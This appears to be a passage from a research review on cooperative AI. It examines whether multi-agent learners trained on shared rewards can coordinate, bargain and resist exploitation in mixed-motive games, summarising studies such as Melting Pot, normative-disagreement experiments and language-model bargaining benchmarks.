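Testing an agent only with cooperative partners can't show whether it cooperates out of blind habit or for mutual benefit. Over ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that always cooperates earns 30 with a cooperative partner, and so does one that plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. Against a partner that always defects, the first agent earns 0 and the second earns 9. An agent that cooperates for mutual benefit would stop helping the defector, and would start again if the defector began cooperating, whereas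 one acting out of habit would keep helping throughout.

The Cooperative AI Foundation makes the same distinction when it separates cooperativeness from pure altruism. It expects few people to deploy an agent that anyone can exploit. A habit of unconditional help might therefore survive the move to a mixed-motive game but disappear in the next round of training. Experimenters could measure how durable the habit is by continuing to train the agent at λ = 0 and comparing its cooperation with that of an agent trained at λ = 0 from the start.

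Researchers could also rename the actions, which should eliminate a habit tied to particular moves. When Camerer and Knez renumbered the choices in their dilemma, most of the effect disappeared. Their students also carried over an expectation about their partner, so an experiment on habit in AI agents would need to measure what the agent expects its partner to do as well as the agent's own actions.

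Some traits may not divide neatly into ability and willingness. A reader's comment on *Cooperative AI*, an introductory post by a member of the foundation's staff, gives skill at building trust as an example. The commenter suspects that the AI best at building trust can't also be the best liar, because the two require different characters. If so, training on shared rewards might make an agent worse at deception, and the honest and dishonest uses of a skill would not transfer equally.

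### What the three views predict

The predictions below are for direct transfer from λ = 1 to λ = 0, with an agent that can read the new incentives and is told to pursue its own score. Changing that instruction but not the game would test willingness separately, because on the intermediate view the agent should treat others differently but its forecasts should stay just as accurate.

People who argue that coordination skills are general sometimes claim only that the agent will do well for itself. The intermediate view predicts this too, so the table uses their stronger claim that the agent's partners also benefit.

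| Test | Coordination skills are general | Shared rewards leave agents unprepared | Ability carries over but willingness does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated social dilemma | Cooperates with cooperators and stops helping defectors | Keeps helping defectors | Predicts the partner well, and cooperates only while that raises its own score |
| Bargaining problem | Reaches efficient deals that also suit the partner | Reveals what it wants and accepts poor terms, or fails to agree | Reaches deals, but uses what it learns about the partner to take a larger share |
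| Partner that lies | Discounts the liar and goes on sharing honest information | Believes the liar | Discounts the liar, and lies when that pays |
| Others with a chance to collude | Coordinates quickly, but not at the expense of outsiders | Follows the others' lead and loses when one of them cheats | Coordinates quickly, and harms outsiders when that pays |

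## Agreeing when the players prefer different agreements

Two friends want to go to a concert together. One prefers Bach and the other prefers Stravinsky, but both would rather hear the wrong composer in company than the right one alone. Game theorists call this game Bach or Stravinsky, or Battle of the Sexes:

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

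The game resembles the corridor game, because either concert works as long as both friends choose it. Neither friend gains by abandoning a concert they have agreed on, so it is not a social dilemma. But the friends prefer different concerts, which makes it a bargaining problem. If coordination skills are general, an agent that can settle on a convention with a stranger should also be able to settle on a concert.

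### Why the best common rule is no longer stable

Suppose the designers of two agents follow the logic of Other-Play and look for the best rule that both agents can use without an arbitrary agreement. The game looks the same if the friends trade places and the concerts do too, so the rule can't favour a composer and can only set how often each agent insists on its own favourite. If both insist with probability p, they meet at Bach with probability p(1 − p), when the Bach lover insists and the other gives way, and at Stravinsky with the same probability. Each agent's average score is 3p(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 4p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2, where each scores 1.

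An agent that expects its partner to follow this rule can do better by always insisting. It then hears its favourite half the time and scores 1.5, while its partner's score falls to 0.5. If both agents always insist, both score 0. The only rule that both could follow without either gaining by switching is to insist with probability p = 3/4. Insisting then earns 3 × 1/4 and giving way earns 1 × 3/4, so each agent scores 0.75 either way, which is less than if both had kept to the original rule.

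*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) proves that when interchangeable players share a reward, the best rule for them to have in common is always a Nash equilibrium, so no player can gain by departing from it alone. In the paper's example, one group of people needs a ride home and another needs a ride to work. Two taxis share a payoff of 2 if they split up and 1 if they go to the same group. If both toss a coin, they average 1.5, and neither can improve on that alone. If one taxi could gain by leaning towards one group, the other would gain too, so a rule telling both to lean slightly that way would beat the coin toss. In Bach or Stravinsky at p = 1/2, by contrast, an agent that leans towards its favourite gains exactly as much as its partner loses.

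The temptation to insist weakens as the incentive weight λ rises. Against a partner that mixes half and half, always insisting raises an agent's reward by (1 − λ)/2. The stable rule is p = (3 + λ)/(4 + 4λ), which falls from 3/4 at λ = 0 to 1/2 at λ = 1. At λ = 1/2, p is about 0.58 and each agent still scores 0.97. Emmons and colleagues show that their result still holds under small departures from a shared payoff, so a method built for common interest should do little harm when the conflict is mild.

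Both agents do much better if they can see the same coin flip. They go to Bach on heads and to Stravinsky on tails, for an average of 2 each. Neither gains by going against the coin, because it would end up alone. In a repeated game they can take turns instead. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) identifies turn-taking as the efficient and fair outcome in a closely related game, where the players must choose different actions to earn anything.

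### When fairness does not settle it

A coin works here because the two friends are in the same position. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, call a bargaining problem symmetric if, for every pair of payoffs the players can reach, they can also reach the same pair with the players swapped. Their asymmetric version changes the numbers:

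| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Stastny and colleagues compare possible agreements using welfare functions, which score an outcome for the players as a group. They require a welfare function to be impartial, so that its score doesn't depend on which player gets which payoff, and to pick an outcome where no player can do better without another doing worse. Under these requirements, the second player can't justify demanding payoffs of (1, 11) over (15, 10), because an impartial function must rank (1, 11) equal to (11, 1), and (15, 10) is better than (11, 1) for both players.

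In the asymmetric concert game, the requirements leave several candidates:

| Welfare function | What it maximises | Its choice | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The sum of the payoffs | Always Bach | 4, 1 |
| Egalitarian | The lower of the two payoffs | Always Stravinsky | 2, 2 |
| Nash | The product of the players' gains over no agreement | Each concert half the time | 3, 1.5 |

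The utilitarian choice depends on the scale of each player's payoffs. If the column player's payoffs were all three times as large, the sums would be 7 for Bach and 8 for Stravinsky, and the utilitarian choice would change to Stravinsky. The Nash choice would stay the same, since tripling one player's payoffs triples every product. But the Nash function can leave a player worse off when the available payoffs improve. The egalitarian function avoids that problem but, like the utilitarian one, depends on the scale of the payoffs.

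Stastny and colleagues use the term "normative disagreement" for cases where designers train their agents on different welfare functions. This can happen even when neither player is selfish. Suppose the row player's designer is egalitarian and the column player's is utilitarian. The row player goes to Stravinsky and the column player goes to Bach. Each gives up the concert it prefers for a defensible reason, but both get nothing because they went to different concerts.

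### Agents that trained apart

Stastny and colleagues tested two training methods already known to produce cooperation in social dilemmas. In Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA, each agent considers how a change in its own policy will affect what its partner learns next. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat trains a cooperative policy and a punishing one, and switches to the second when the partner appears to defect. In the original version of tit-for-tat, the cooperative policy maximises the players' total payoff. Stastny and colleagues let the designer choose another welfare function, such as an inequality-averse one that subtracts a penalty when the players' rewards differ.

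The experiments used two pairs of environments, each made up of a social dilemma and an asymmetric bargaining game. The simpler pair was the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the repeated concert game. The other pair took place on a grid. In the Coin Game, a player gets 1 for any coin it picks up but loses 2 when the other player takes a coin of its colour, so together they do best if each leaves the other's coins alone. In the bargaining version, players can collect a "cooperation coin" only by stepping on it together, and it is worth more to one of them. The disadvantaged player can also collect a "disagreement coin" alone. The total payoff is highest if both always go for the cooperation coin, but the division is more equal if the disadvantaged player sometimes takes the disagreement coin.

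In the two social dilemmas, agents from separate runs usually cooperated. In the concert game they often didn't. The numbers come from an earlier draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, and are averages per round over 40 training runs:

| Method | Partner | Row player | Column player |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Same run | 2.69 | 1.34 |
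| LOLA | Another run | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| Tit-for-tat, utilitarian | Same run | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Tit-for-tat, utilitarian | Another run, same welfare function | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Tit-for-tat, inequality-averse | Same run | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Tit-for-tat, inequality-averse | Another run, same welfare function | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Tit-for-tat | Another run, different welfare function | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Different LOLA runs settled on always choosing Bach, always choosing Stravinsky or taking turns. Each pattern was efficient in self-play, but agents from different runs did poorly when paired. If two players each chose a concert by tossing their own coin, one would average 1.5 and the other 0.75. The paired LOLA agents did slightly worse than this.

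In the LOLA result, a method fails to transfer from one mixed-motive game to another, but a conflict of interest may not be the main cause. Self-play agents fail in the same way in the corridor game, where the players don't care which side they use. The conflict does change the remedy. In zero-shot coordination, designers can agree on a training method in advance because none of them loses by it, whereas here the choice of method may decide who gets a payoff of 4 and who gets 1.

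The tit-for-tat results bear more directly on the move from common to mixed interests. Maximising the total payoff is the same as training at λ = 1, so the utilitarian agents learned their cooperative policy in a common-interest version of the game. Stastny and colleagues report that tit-for-tat doesn't treat a partner's different norm in the concert game as defection, so the agents kept using that policy. The result is therefore close to direct transfer. A policy trained on a shared reward did well with unfamiliar partners trained on the same reward, but earned nothing with partners trained to favour equality. Training on the shared reward had also taught the agent a utilitarian way of dividing payoffs, which benefits it as the row player but gives it only half its possible payoff as the column player.

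These experiments don't test what an agent learns from practice with strangers, because the tit-for-tat agents trained only in self-play. The agents also knew each other's rewards exactly, so they failed because they had no way to respond to what the partner wanted, not because they didn't know it. The results come from selected runs. In the concert game, Stastny and colleagues discarded runs in which an agent trained on the utilitarian function learned the egalitarian outcome instead.

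### Flexible agents and firm ones

The proposed remedy is a norm-adaptive policy, which can follow different norms depending on what has happened so far. In the tit-for-tat version, the designer gives the agent a set of acceptable welfare functions, and the agent starts by following one of them. If its partner seems to be following another function in the set, the agent picks again at random from the set. It punishes only behaviour that none of the functions would explain.

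In the bargaining version of the Coin Game, Stastny and colleagues scored each pairing from 0, for a complete failure to cooperate, to 1, for the best outcome under either welfare function:

| One player accepts | Other player accepts utilitarian only | Other player accepts inequality-averse only | Other player accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian only** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Inequality-averse only** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
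| **Both** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Players with different norms scored only 0.12 when the disadvantaged player's norm allowed it to take a disagreement coin and its partner was utilitarian, probably because the player took the coin and the partner punished it. With the norms reversed, the score was 0.92, probably because the disadvantaged player asked for less than its partner would have allowed, which left nothing to punish. Making one player flexible in the low-scoring pairing raised the score to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which player it was. However, the score counts any efficient outcome as a success, so it doesn't show which player gave up more to reach agreement.

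In the draft, Stastny and colleagues work out who pays in the concert game. Before play, each agent announces the welfare functions it accepts. If the two lists overlap, the agents draw one function from the overlap at random, and otherwise each follows its own favourite. The average payoffs are:

| | Column accepts inequality-averse only | Column accepts both |
|---|---|---|
| **Row accepts utilitarian only** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
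| **Row accepts both** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

An agent does better by being firm (accepting only one concert) when its partner is flexible (accepting either), and by being flexible when its partner is firm. The agents have replaced their bargaining problem with a game of Chicken, in which being firm scores higher than being flexible as long as fewer than a third of partners are firm. In a common-interest game, the same procedure gives agents no reason to be firm. When both concerts are worth 1 to both players, a flexible agent scores 1 with every partner, and a firm agent can never do better.

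The trade-off follows from the definition of equilibrium, so more careful design can't remove it. Suppose the utilitarian pair of policies is an equilibrium with average payoffs of 4 and 1, and the egalitarian pair is an equilibrium with 2 and 2. Now let a utilitarian row player meet an egalitarian column player. The row player can't average more than 2, because otherwise a row player in the egalitarian equilibrium would gain by switching to the utilitarian policy. By the same reasoning, the column player can't average more than 1. The two can stay within both limits only if they fail to coordinate in at least a third of the rounds. An agent that concedes enough to avoid those losses gives its partner a reason not to concede, and Stastny and colleagues call such an agent exploitable.

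*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) considers a way to reduce the trade-off when each player submits a computer program that can respond to the other's program. If the default programs would clash, the players can renegotiate and move to an outcome that both prefer. According to the paper, neither player has a reason to reject the other's rule for selecting that outcome, because each can adjust which outcomes it accepts to fit whatever rule they adopt. This would limit the damage from a clash, but only between agents that can condition on each other's programs, which strangers often can't do.

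### What a coordinator could bring along

A defender of transfer can reply that following a partner's norm is much like following a partner's convention. The agent has to notice that the partner expects something different, work out what it expects, and change its own behaviour. Agents trained with many partners in common-interest games practise all of this. There is also some support for the reply in how the norm-adaptive policy was developed. Stastny and colleagues describe their policy as a more general variant of a method that Craig Boutilier proposed in 1999 for pure coordination games, so the method, at least in outline, did transfer to mixed-motive settings.

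The reply is more convincing about recognising a norm than about deciding whether to accept it. Agents trained with *ConventionPlay*, for example, try out a more valuable convention and give way if the partner doesn't follow. In their training, partners that didn't follow were unable to. A bargaining partner may instead be unwilling, and may be waiting for the agent to give way first.

Suppose an agent and its partner are the friends with payoffs of 3 and 1, they play 20 rounds, and the partner starts by insisting on the concert it prefers. If the agent gives way at once, it earns 20 points. If it holds out for five rounds, it earns 45 points if the partner then yields for good, and 15 if the partner never yields and the agent gives way after all. Holding out is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the partner will yield is above one in six. At λ = 1 both concerts are worth 4 to each player,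 so holding out for five rounds loses 20 points and can't gain anything. An agent trained on that version of the game would learn to give way immediately, which would make it good at coordinating but easy for an insistent partner to exploit when their preferences differ.

### Language models and bargaining

Work on language models since 2024 has tested independently developed agents in both common-interest and mixed-motive games, but without varying how they were trained. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models questions in which players succeed by choosing the same answer without communicating. People solve such problems with focal points, which are options that stand out for reasons other than their payoff. The models often matched or beat people, but did worse when the obvious answer depended on culture.

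They also had two models play the Bargaining Table against recorded human choices. Discs lie on a nine-by-nine board, and each player assigns every disc to itself or to the other. If the two agree, the chosen player gets the disc's value. If they disagree, both lose a fifth of that value. Both players want to avoid disputes, but each wants the discs. The average scores with the basic instructions, and with prompts to be greedy or cooperative, were:

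| Model | Instructions | Model's score | Human's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | Basic | 28.47 | 18.81 |
| GPT-oss-120B | Basic | 28.53 | 32.03 |
| GPT-oss-120B | Greedy | 27.32 | 31.51 |
| GPT-oss-120B | Cooperative | 29.10 | 32.89 |

Aharon and colleagues conclude that larger models do better, but with the basic instructions, almost all the benefit of the larger model went to the human player. The larger model avoided more disputes without winning more for itself, much as the norm-adaptive agents did. It played much like a simple strategy that gives each disc to the nearer player, so the board may have provided a focal point for dividing the discs. If so, an ability to spot focal points would help in both kinds of game, as the defender of transfer claims. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help in either. These parallels hint that ability in the two kinds of game is correlated,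 but a comparison of two models from one family can't establish that. The human players were also recorded, so they couldn't exploit a model that gave in.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is a larger comparison, covering 25 models and 38 games, including Bach or Stravinsky with payoffs of 10 and 7. In the coordination games, the models matched their partner's choice between 62% and 85% of the time. Those averages include matching pennies, in which one player is trying *not* to match, so they are an imprecise measure of skill at Bach or Stravinsky. When 16 of the models played bargaining games against each other, their average demands ranged from 32% to 51% of the total, and Affonso finds no link between how much a model demanded and how often it cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. If so, cooperation in the dilemma is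 a poor predictor of how firmly a model bargains. But Affonso also reports results that fit poorly with that conclusion: in one of the bargaining games, the highly cooperative Claude models demanded 32% to 41%, and OpenAI's newest models demanded more. In that game, the players name shares of 100 tokens and get nothing if the shares add up to more than 100. An even split is the obvious answer, so normative disagreement hardly arises.

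Repeated play helps some models coordinate. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), which used models that are now old, pairs playing repeated Bach or Stravinsky coordinated better as the game went on. By the end, Claude 3.5 coordinated almost perfectly, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. Communication does not always help. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) found that messages helped in the prisoner's dilemma but slightly reduced coordination in Bach or Stravinsky for Llama 4 Maverick, based on a small number of runs.

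A theoretical result gives more reason for optimism about repeated play. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) proves that agents which learn their opponents' strategies from past rounds, and respond increasingly well to them, eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium in a broad class of infinitely repeated games. The agents need no special training for this, but their initial beliefs must give some weight to the strategies the others actually use. In the concert game, always choosing Bach, always choosing Stravinsky and taking turns are all equilibria, and the theorem doesn't determine which one the agents will reach or how many rounds they will fail to coordinate first. The experiments used a single model, Qwen 3.5-27B, paired with copies of itself, which are the partners least likely to hold a different norm.

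### A test that would separate the views

None of these studies tested an agent in a bargaining problem after it had practised with strangers at λ = 1. Researchers could fill this gap by running the direct-transfer experiment, with its two baselines, on a language model in the repeated concert game, using both the symmetric and the asymmetric payoffs.

The choice of partners matters most. *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) is a starting point. It tests trained negotiators alongside a "Tough" bargainer that never accepts an offer and a "Soft" one that always does. The concert game would also need partners that take turns, partners that follow each of the welfare functions, and partners that insist for five rounds and then yield.

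Researchers would have to report how often the players met and how they divided the payoff as separate results. If practice with strangers transfers, a model that practised with strangers at λ = 1 should meet its partners sooner than the baseline that practised only with copies of itself. Pairing the model with partners that insist and then yield would test whether it has also learned when to hold out. If it gives way to these partners as quickly as to partners that never yield, while the baseline trained at λ = 0 waits for them to yield, then training on shared rewards has taught it to find an agreement but not to bargain over one.

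## Agents trained for group reward among self-interested strangers

An agent that concedes too easily gets a poor deal in a bargaining problem and may get nothing in a social dilemma, where the other players can take what it gives and return nothing. Researchers often train agents for social dilemmas on the group's total reward, which sets the incentive weight λ to 1 and removes the temptation to defect. These agents usually learn to cooperate with each other, but they may later meet self-interested strangers.

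### How Melting Pot works

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced the main test of this. Melting Pot began as a set of 21 games for two to sixteen players. Researchers train a group of agents on a game, freeze their policies and place the agents among unfamiliar "background" players. The score is the average reward of only the tested agents.

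In some tests the agents outnumber the strangers, and in others one or a few agents join a larger group and may have to follow its conventions. The designers made the strangers by training players to behave in particular ways and linking the behaviours with simple code. In the game Clean Up, for example, one stranger cleans the river only if others are cleaning it.

The games range from common interest to pure conflict. Two are set in kitchens modelled on Overcooked, one of them divided by a counter as in Forced Coordination. In Pure Coordination, players collect coloured items and earn points if they meet someone who has collected the same colour. In the prisoner's dilemma, players also collect items, but the items stand for cooperating and defecting, and a player who has collected more of one kind is more likely to play that action. In Clean Up, players eat fruit that stops growing when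 the river gets too dirty, but cleaning the river takes them away from the fruit. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the collection to over 50 games and 250 tests, most of them with mixed motives.

Each agent trains and plays in a single game, so Melting Pot doesn't test whether an agent trained in the kitchen game can handle the prisoner's dilemma. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) describes a closer test, in which agents train on five Melting Pot games and play a sixth. But whichever game the researchers hold out, the other five include both coordination games and social dilemmas, so a good score wouldn't show whether the coordination practice helped.

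### From the group to strangers

Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three learning algorithms, each in two versions. In the selfish version, agents learned from their own rewards (λ = 0). In the version they call prosocial, agents learned from the average reward of everyone in the game (λ = 1).

The tests measure direct transfer for the prosocial agents in a social dilemma, because these agents train for everyone's reward but only their own side's points count when they play with strangers. The selfish agents, trained at λ = 0, are the baseline. However, neither group practised with strangers, so the comparison tests the effect of a shared reward, not the skills that methods such as Other-Play teach.

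The averages below combine Leibo and colleagues' raw scores for the three algorithms across all the tests with strangers in each game. Scores are comparable only within a row. In Commons Harvest, apples stop growing back in any patch the players strip bare.

| Game | Selfish, own group | Selfish, strangers | Prosocial, own group | Prosocial, strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 7.2 | 21.0 | 20.5 | 7.7 |
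| Chicken | 14.3 | 27.6 | 23.6 | 14.8 |
| Commons Harvest (open map) | 16.2 | 16.3 | 60.3 | 15.7 |
| Stag hunt | 28.7 | 31.8 | 31.0 | 16.2 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 9.7 | 4.1 | 9.6 | 1.4 |
| Pure Coordination | 4.3 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 1.6 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the prosocial agents earned almost three times as much as the selfish ones when each played within its own group. Among strangers, they earned a little over a third as much as the selfish ones. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the prosocial agents had learned only to cooperate, because they never met a defector in training. This fits the view that shared rewards leave agents unprepared for conflict, but the agents couldn't observe that the incentives had changed, so the low scores may reflect habit rather than inability.

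Whether prosocial agents are "less robust" also depends on whose score counts. The selfish agents earned nearly three times as much with strangers as with each other, which is possible only if some strangers cooperated while the selfish agents defected. Part of their advantage therefore came from exploiting generous strangers rather than from resisting selfish ones. The strangers earned more on average with prosocial agents than with selfish ones. In Chicken, the prosocial agents raised the strangers' rewards considerably but made them slightly less equal, probably because not every stranger found a prosocial agent to exploit.

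Another part of the gap is unrelated to conflict between players. In Pure Coordination, two players who meet always earn the same, so neither can exploit the other. The prosocial agents still scored about 30% less than the selfish ones among strangers, and they also did worse in their own group. Leibo and colleagues note that the difficulty of assigning credit for a shared reward can produce agents that do nothing while others work. The gap in the prisoner's dilemma was about twice as large, at 63%, so the credit assignment problem probably explains only part of it.

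Clean Up was the main exception. Selfish agents scored zero in their own group with all three algorithms, because they never learned to keep the river clean, while the prosocial versions averaged between 37 and 189. With V-MPO, the best algorithm overall, prosocial agents also scored higher than selfish ones among strangers, for example by 272 to 82 in one test. A shared reward can therefore help agents learn a form of cooperation that selfish agents never do. Leibo and colleagues conclude that agents need to balance selfish and prosocial behaviour according to the situation.

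The kitchens, the closest link to the research on Overcooked, add almost nothing to the comparison, since no agent of either kind learned to cook. In one test, a player that chose its actions at random still averaged 199 points, because the strangers did the cooking and everyone received the reward.

### The contest

In 2023 a contest invited teams to submit agents for four Melting Pot games: the prisoner's dilemma, Clean Up, a contest over territory, and a farming game in which players gain by planting the same crop but prefer different ones. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, report that 23 teams reached the final, which used 51 tests the teams had not seen. Eight of the teams beat the best published baseline.

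The winning team wrote its agents' rules by hand. In the territory game, each agent began with a fixed sequence of turns and shots. If a neighbour didn't perform the same sequence, the agent treated it as a stranger. In Clean Up, the agents lined up along a wall, and after 35 steps the two nearest the water went to clean while the others ate. A cleaner went off to eat once it had seen enough other players in the water, so the agents could leave the work to strangers who were willing to clean.

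The opening sequence is an arbitrary convention of the kind that Other-Play is meant to remove, since a stranger can't be expected to know it. The designers found it useful for that reason, because it let their agents cooperate with each other and compete with everyone else. In one video from the contest, two agents from the same team killed the only stranger and then shared the territory. Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high scores often treated the background players badly, and that hand-written agents treated them worse than trained ones did.

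In an analysis of eight entries, the winner ranked lowest on the prisoner's dilemma and owed its overall score to a few games in which it excelled. Trivedi and colleagues say that ranking teams separately on each game, and counting the strangers' rewards, would have discouraged such strategies. A successor contest used language models instead.

One of the top six teams started from a method for common-interest games. It trained its agents on the sum of their rewards with a Value Decomposition Network, which learns a value for each agent's action so that these values add up to the team's value. In Clean Up and the farming game, the team found that agents trained only with teammates developed bad habits, so it added players that just gathered food. It also hand-wrote rules for telling teammates from strangers. In the prisoner's dilemma, it assigned each agent to cooperate or defect from the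 start, and stopped the defectors from initiating encounters so that they wouldn't harm each other. This is method transfer at best, and the team added so much that the entry's success is weak evidence of how well the original method works.

### Mixing selfish and generous agents

If agents fail among strangers because their training partners were all alike, training them with partners who have different motives might help. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) tried this using social value orientation, a psychology term for how a person prefers to divide rewards between themselves and others.

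They express the preference as an angle. If an agent earns r and the others earn r̄ on average, the angle is arctan(r̄/r). It is 0° when only the agent earns anything, 45° when the agent earns the same as the others on average, and 90° when only the others earn. Each agent has a target angle θ and learns from the reward

U = r − w |θ − arctan(r̄/r)|

where w sets how much the target matters. An agent with a target of 0° is selfish and one with a target of 90° is altruistic.

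McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, which played in groups of five, on Cleanup and on HarvestPatch, an apple-picking game similar to Commons Harvest. In some populations all the agents had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average. Equality runs from 0, when one agent earns everything, to 1, when all earn the same:

| Targets | HarvestPatch, group total | HarvestPatch, equality | Cleanup, group total | Cleanup, equality |
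|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Uniformly altruistic populations earned high total rewards but divided them very unequally. Some agents still had to eat the apples to collect the rewards, and a few specialised in this while most learned to work for the group. These agents depend on each other's roles, so one that has only ever cleaned would do poorly in a group where nobody else cleans.

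The uniform 45° populations did little better than the selfish ones. This may be because the penalty in the formula depends only on the ratio between rewards, so agents that all earn equally little have already met their target. A 45° target is therefore a preference for equal shares, unlike λ = 1, where an agent cares about the total reward.

Across all populations, the median agent earned 27.8 in mixed HarvestPatch populations, compared with 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, the medians were 14.4 in mixed populations and 4.2 in uniform ones. McKee and colleagues treat the higher medians as a sign that agents in mixed populations had learned more general policies. But they measured these rewards among agents that had trained together, so the results aren't evidence about strangers. Variety alone did not ensure high rewards, since mixed populations with an average of 45° still earned almost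 nothing in Cleanup.

In a later paper, *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Madhushani, McKee and colleagues (2023) did use strangers. They used a simpler reward, r cos θ + r̄ sin θ, which with two players gives the same incentives as an incentive weight of λ = tan θ. They trained partners with angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75° (weights of about −0.3, 0, 1.7 and 3.7), froze them, and trained a selfish agent to respond to them. They then tested that agent with Melting Pot's background players.

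For comparison, other agents trained with partners that were all selfish. One group of these used Fictitious Co-Play, the population method from Overcooked. The scores run from 0 for the worst agent in each test to 1 for the best:

| Game | Mixed partners | Selfish partners | Fictitious Co-Play, selfish partners | Ordinary selfish training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 | 0.847 | 0.850 |
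| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.723 | 0.723 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 | 0.783 | 0.754 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 | 0.846 | 0.660 |

Mixed partners helped slightly in the stag hunt and lowered the score in Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma. Each result rests on only three training runs, so the small differences may be due to chance. Fictitious Co-Play, a method carried over from common-interest games, clearly helped in only one of the four games. That game was Externality Mushrooms, a five-player game in which some mushrooms reward the player who eats them and others reward everyone else.

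Madhushani and colleagues attribute the differences to what the agents could gain by telling their partners apart. In the stag hunt, an agent that meets both cooperators and defectors learns to match them. In Chicken, it learns to do the opposite, defecting against cooperators and giving way to defectors. The behavior learned in Chicken helped with strangers that always cooperated, but most of the strangers in the tests were more likely to defect.

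In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned to defect against everyone. The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0. With these payoffs, neither action is dominant when λ is between 1/4 and 2/3, which corresponds to angles between about 14° and 34°. All four partners had angles outside that range, so each had a dominant action in a single encounter, and in training each learned either to always cooperate or to always defect. A selfish agent scores highest with both types by defecting.

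Some of the strangers in the tests, however, responded to how the agent treated them. If a partner cooperates until the agent first defects and then always defects, an agent that defects throughout ten rounds earns 14 (5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine), while one that always cooperates earns 30. The training partners varied in generosity but none reciprocated, so the agent had no reason to learn that defecting could lose it a partner's later cooperation. Adding partners that play tit-for-tat would address this more directly than widening the range of angles.

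### Methods that work in more than one kind of game

Other researchers have asked whether a learning method suits both kinds of game, without moving trained agents between them. An early example is *Comparative Evaluation of Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2012), which tested five algorithms on all the distinct two-by-two games in which each player ranks the four outcomes without ties. It called a game "no-conflict" if both players had the same favourite outcome. This definition is looser than common interest because it includes the stag hunt.

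The algorithms learned each game from scratch by playing it repeatedly with partners that were also learning and might use a different algorithm. The table gives the percentage of plays in which the pair's total payoff ended up close to the maximum:

| Algorithm | How it chooses | No-conflict games | Conflict games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash Q-learning | Plays an equilibrium, whatever the partner does | 99.4 | 69.5 |
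| Joint action learning | Predicts the partner's actions | 99.2 | 70.2 |
| Conditional joint action learning | Predicts how the partner's actions vary with its own | 99.0 | 71.8 |
| WoLF-PHC | Adjusts its own strategy gradually | 96.4 | 69.9 |
| Regret matching | Favours actions it regrets not having taken | 94.6 | 70.0 |

All five algorithms did much worse in conflict games, though not necessarily because they lost skill. Each tries to raise its own payoff, and may have no reason to maximise the total when interests conflict. The ranking also changed, with Nash Q-learning falling from first to last and conditional joint action learning rising from third to first. The differences in conflict games were small, however, and Albrecht and Ramamoorthy found no clear winner. At least among these five algorithms, performance in no-conflict games was a poor guide to which would do best in conflict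 games.

A much newer method, Albatross, has succeeded at both the cooperative and competitive ends of the range (Mahlau, Schubert and Rosenhahn, 2024, *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games*). It estimates how rational the other player is, assuming that a player chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(τu), where u is the action's expected payoff. At τ = 0 the player acts at random, and as τ rises it chooses the best action more reliably. Albatross first trains a network to imitate players with every value of τ, then trains a second network to respond to them. During play it estimates τ from the other player's moves, usually within 20 to 30 steps.

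In one Overcooked kitchen, Albatross's partner stands closer to the serving counter. If the partner seems competent, Albatross lets it deliver the soup and starts the next one. If not, Albatross fetches a dish and delivers the soup itself. With a partner trained to imitate people, Albatross scored 37.6% more on average than the previous best method. In Battlesnake, snakes try to outlast each other. Against weak opponents, Albatross won more than AlphaZero, the chess and Go program, and against strong ones it won about as much.

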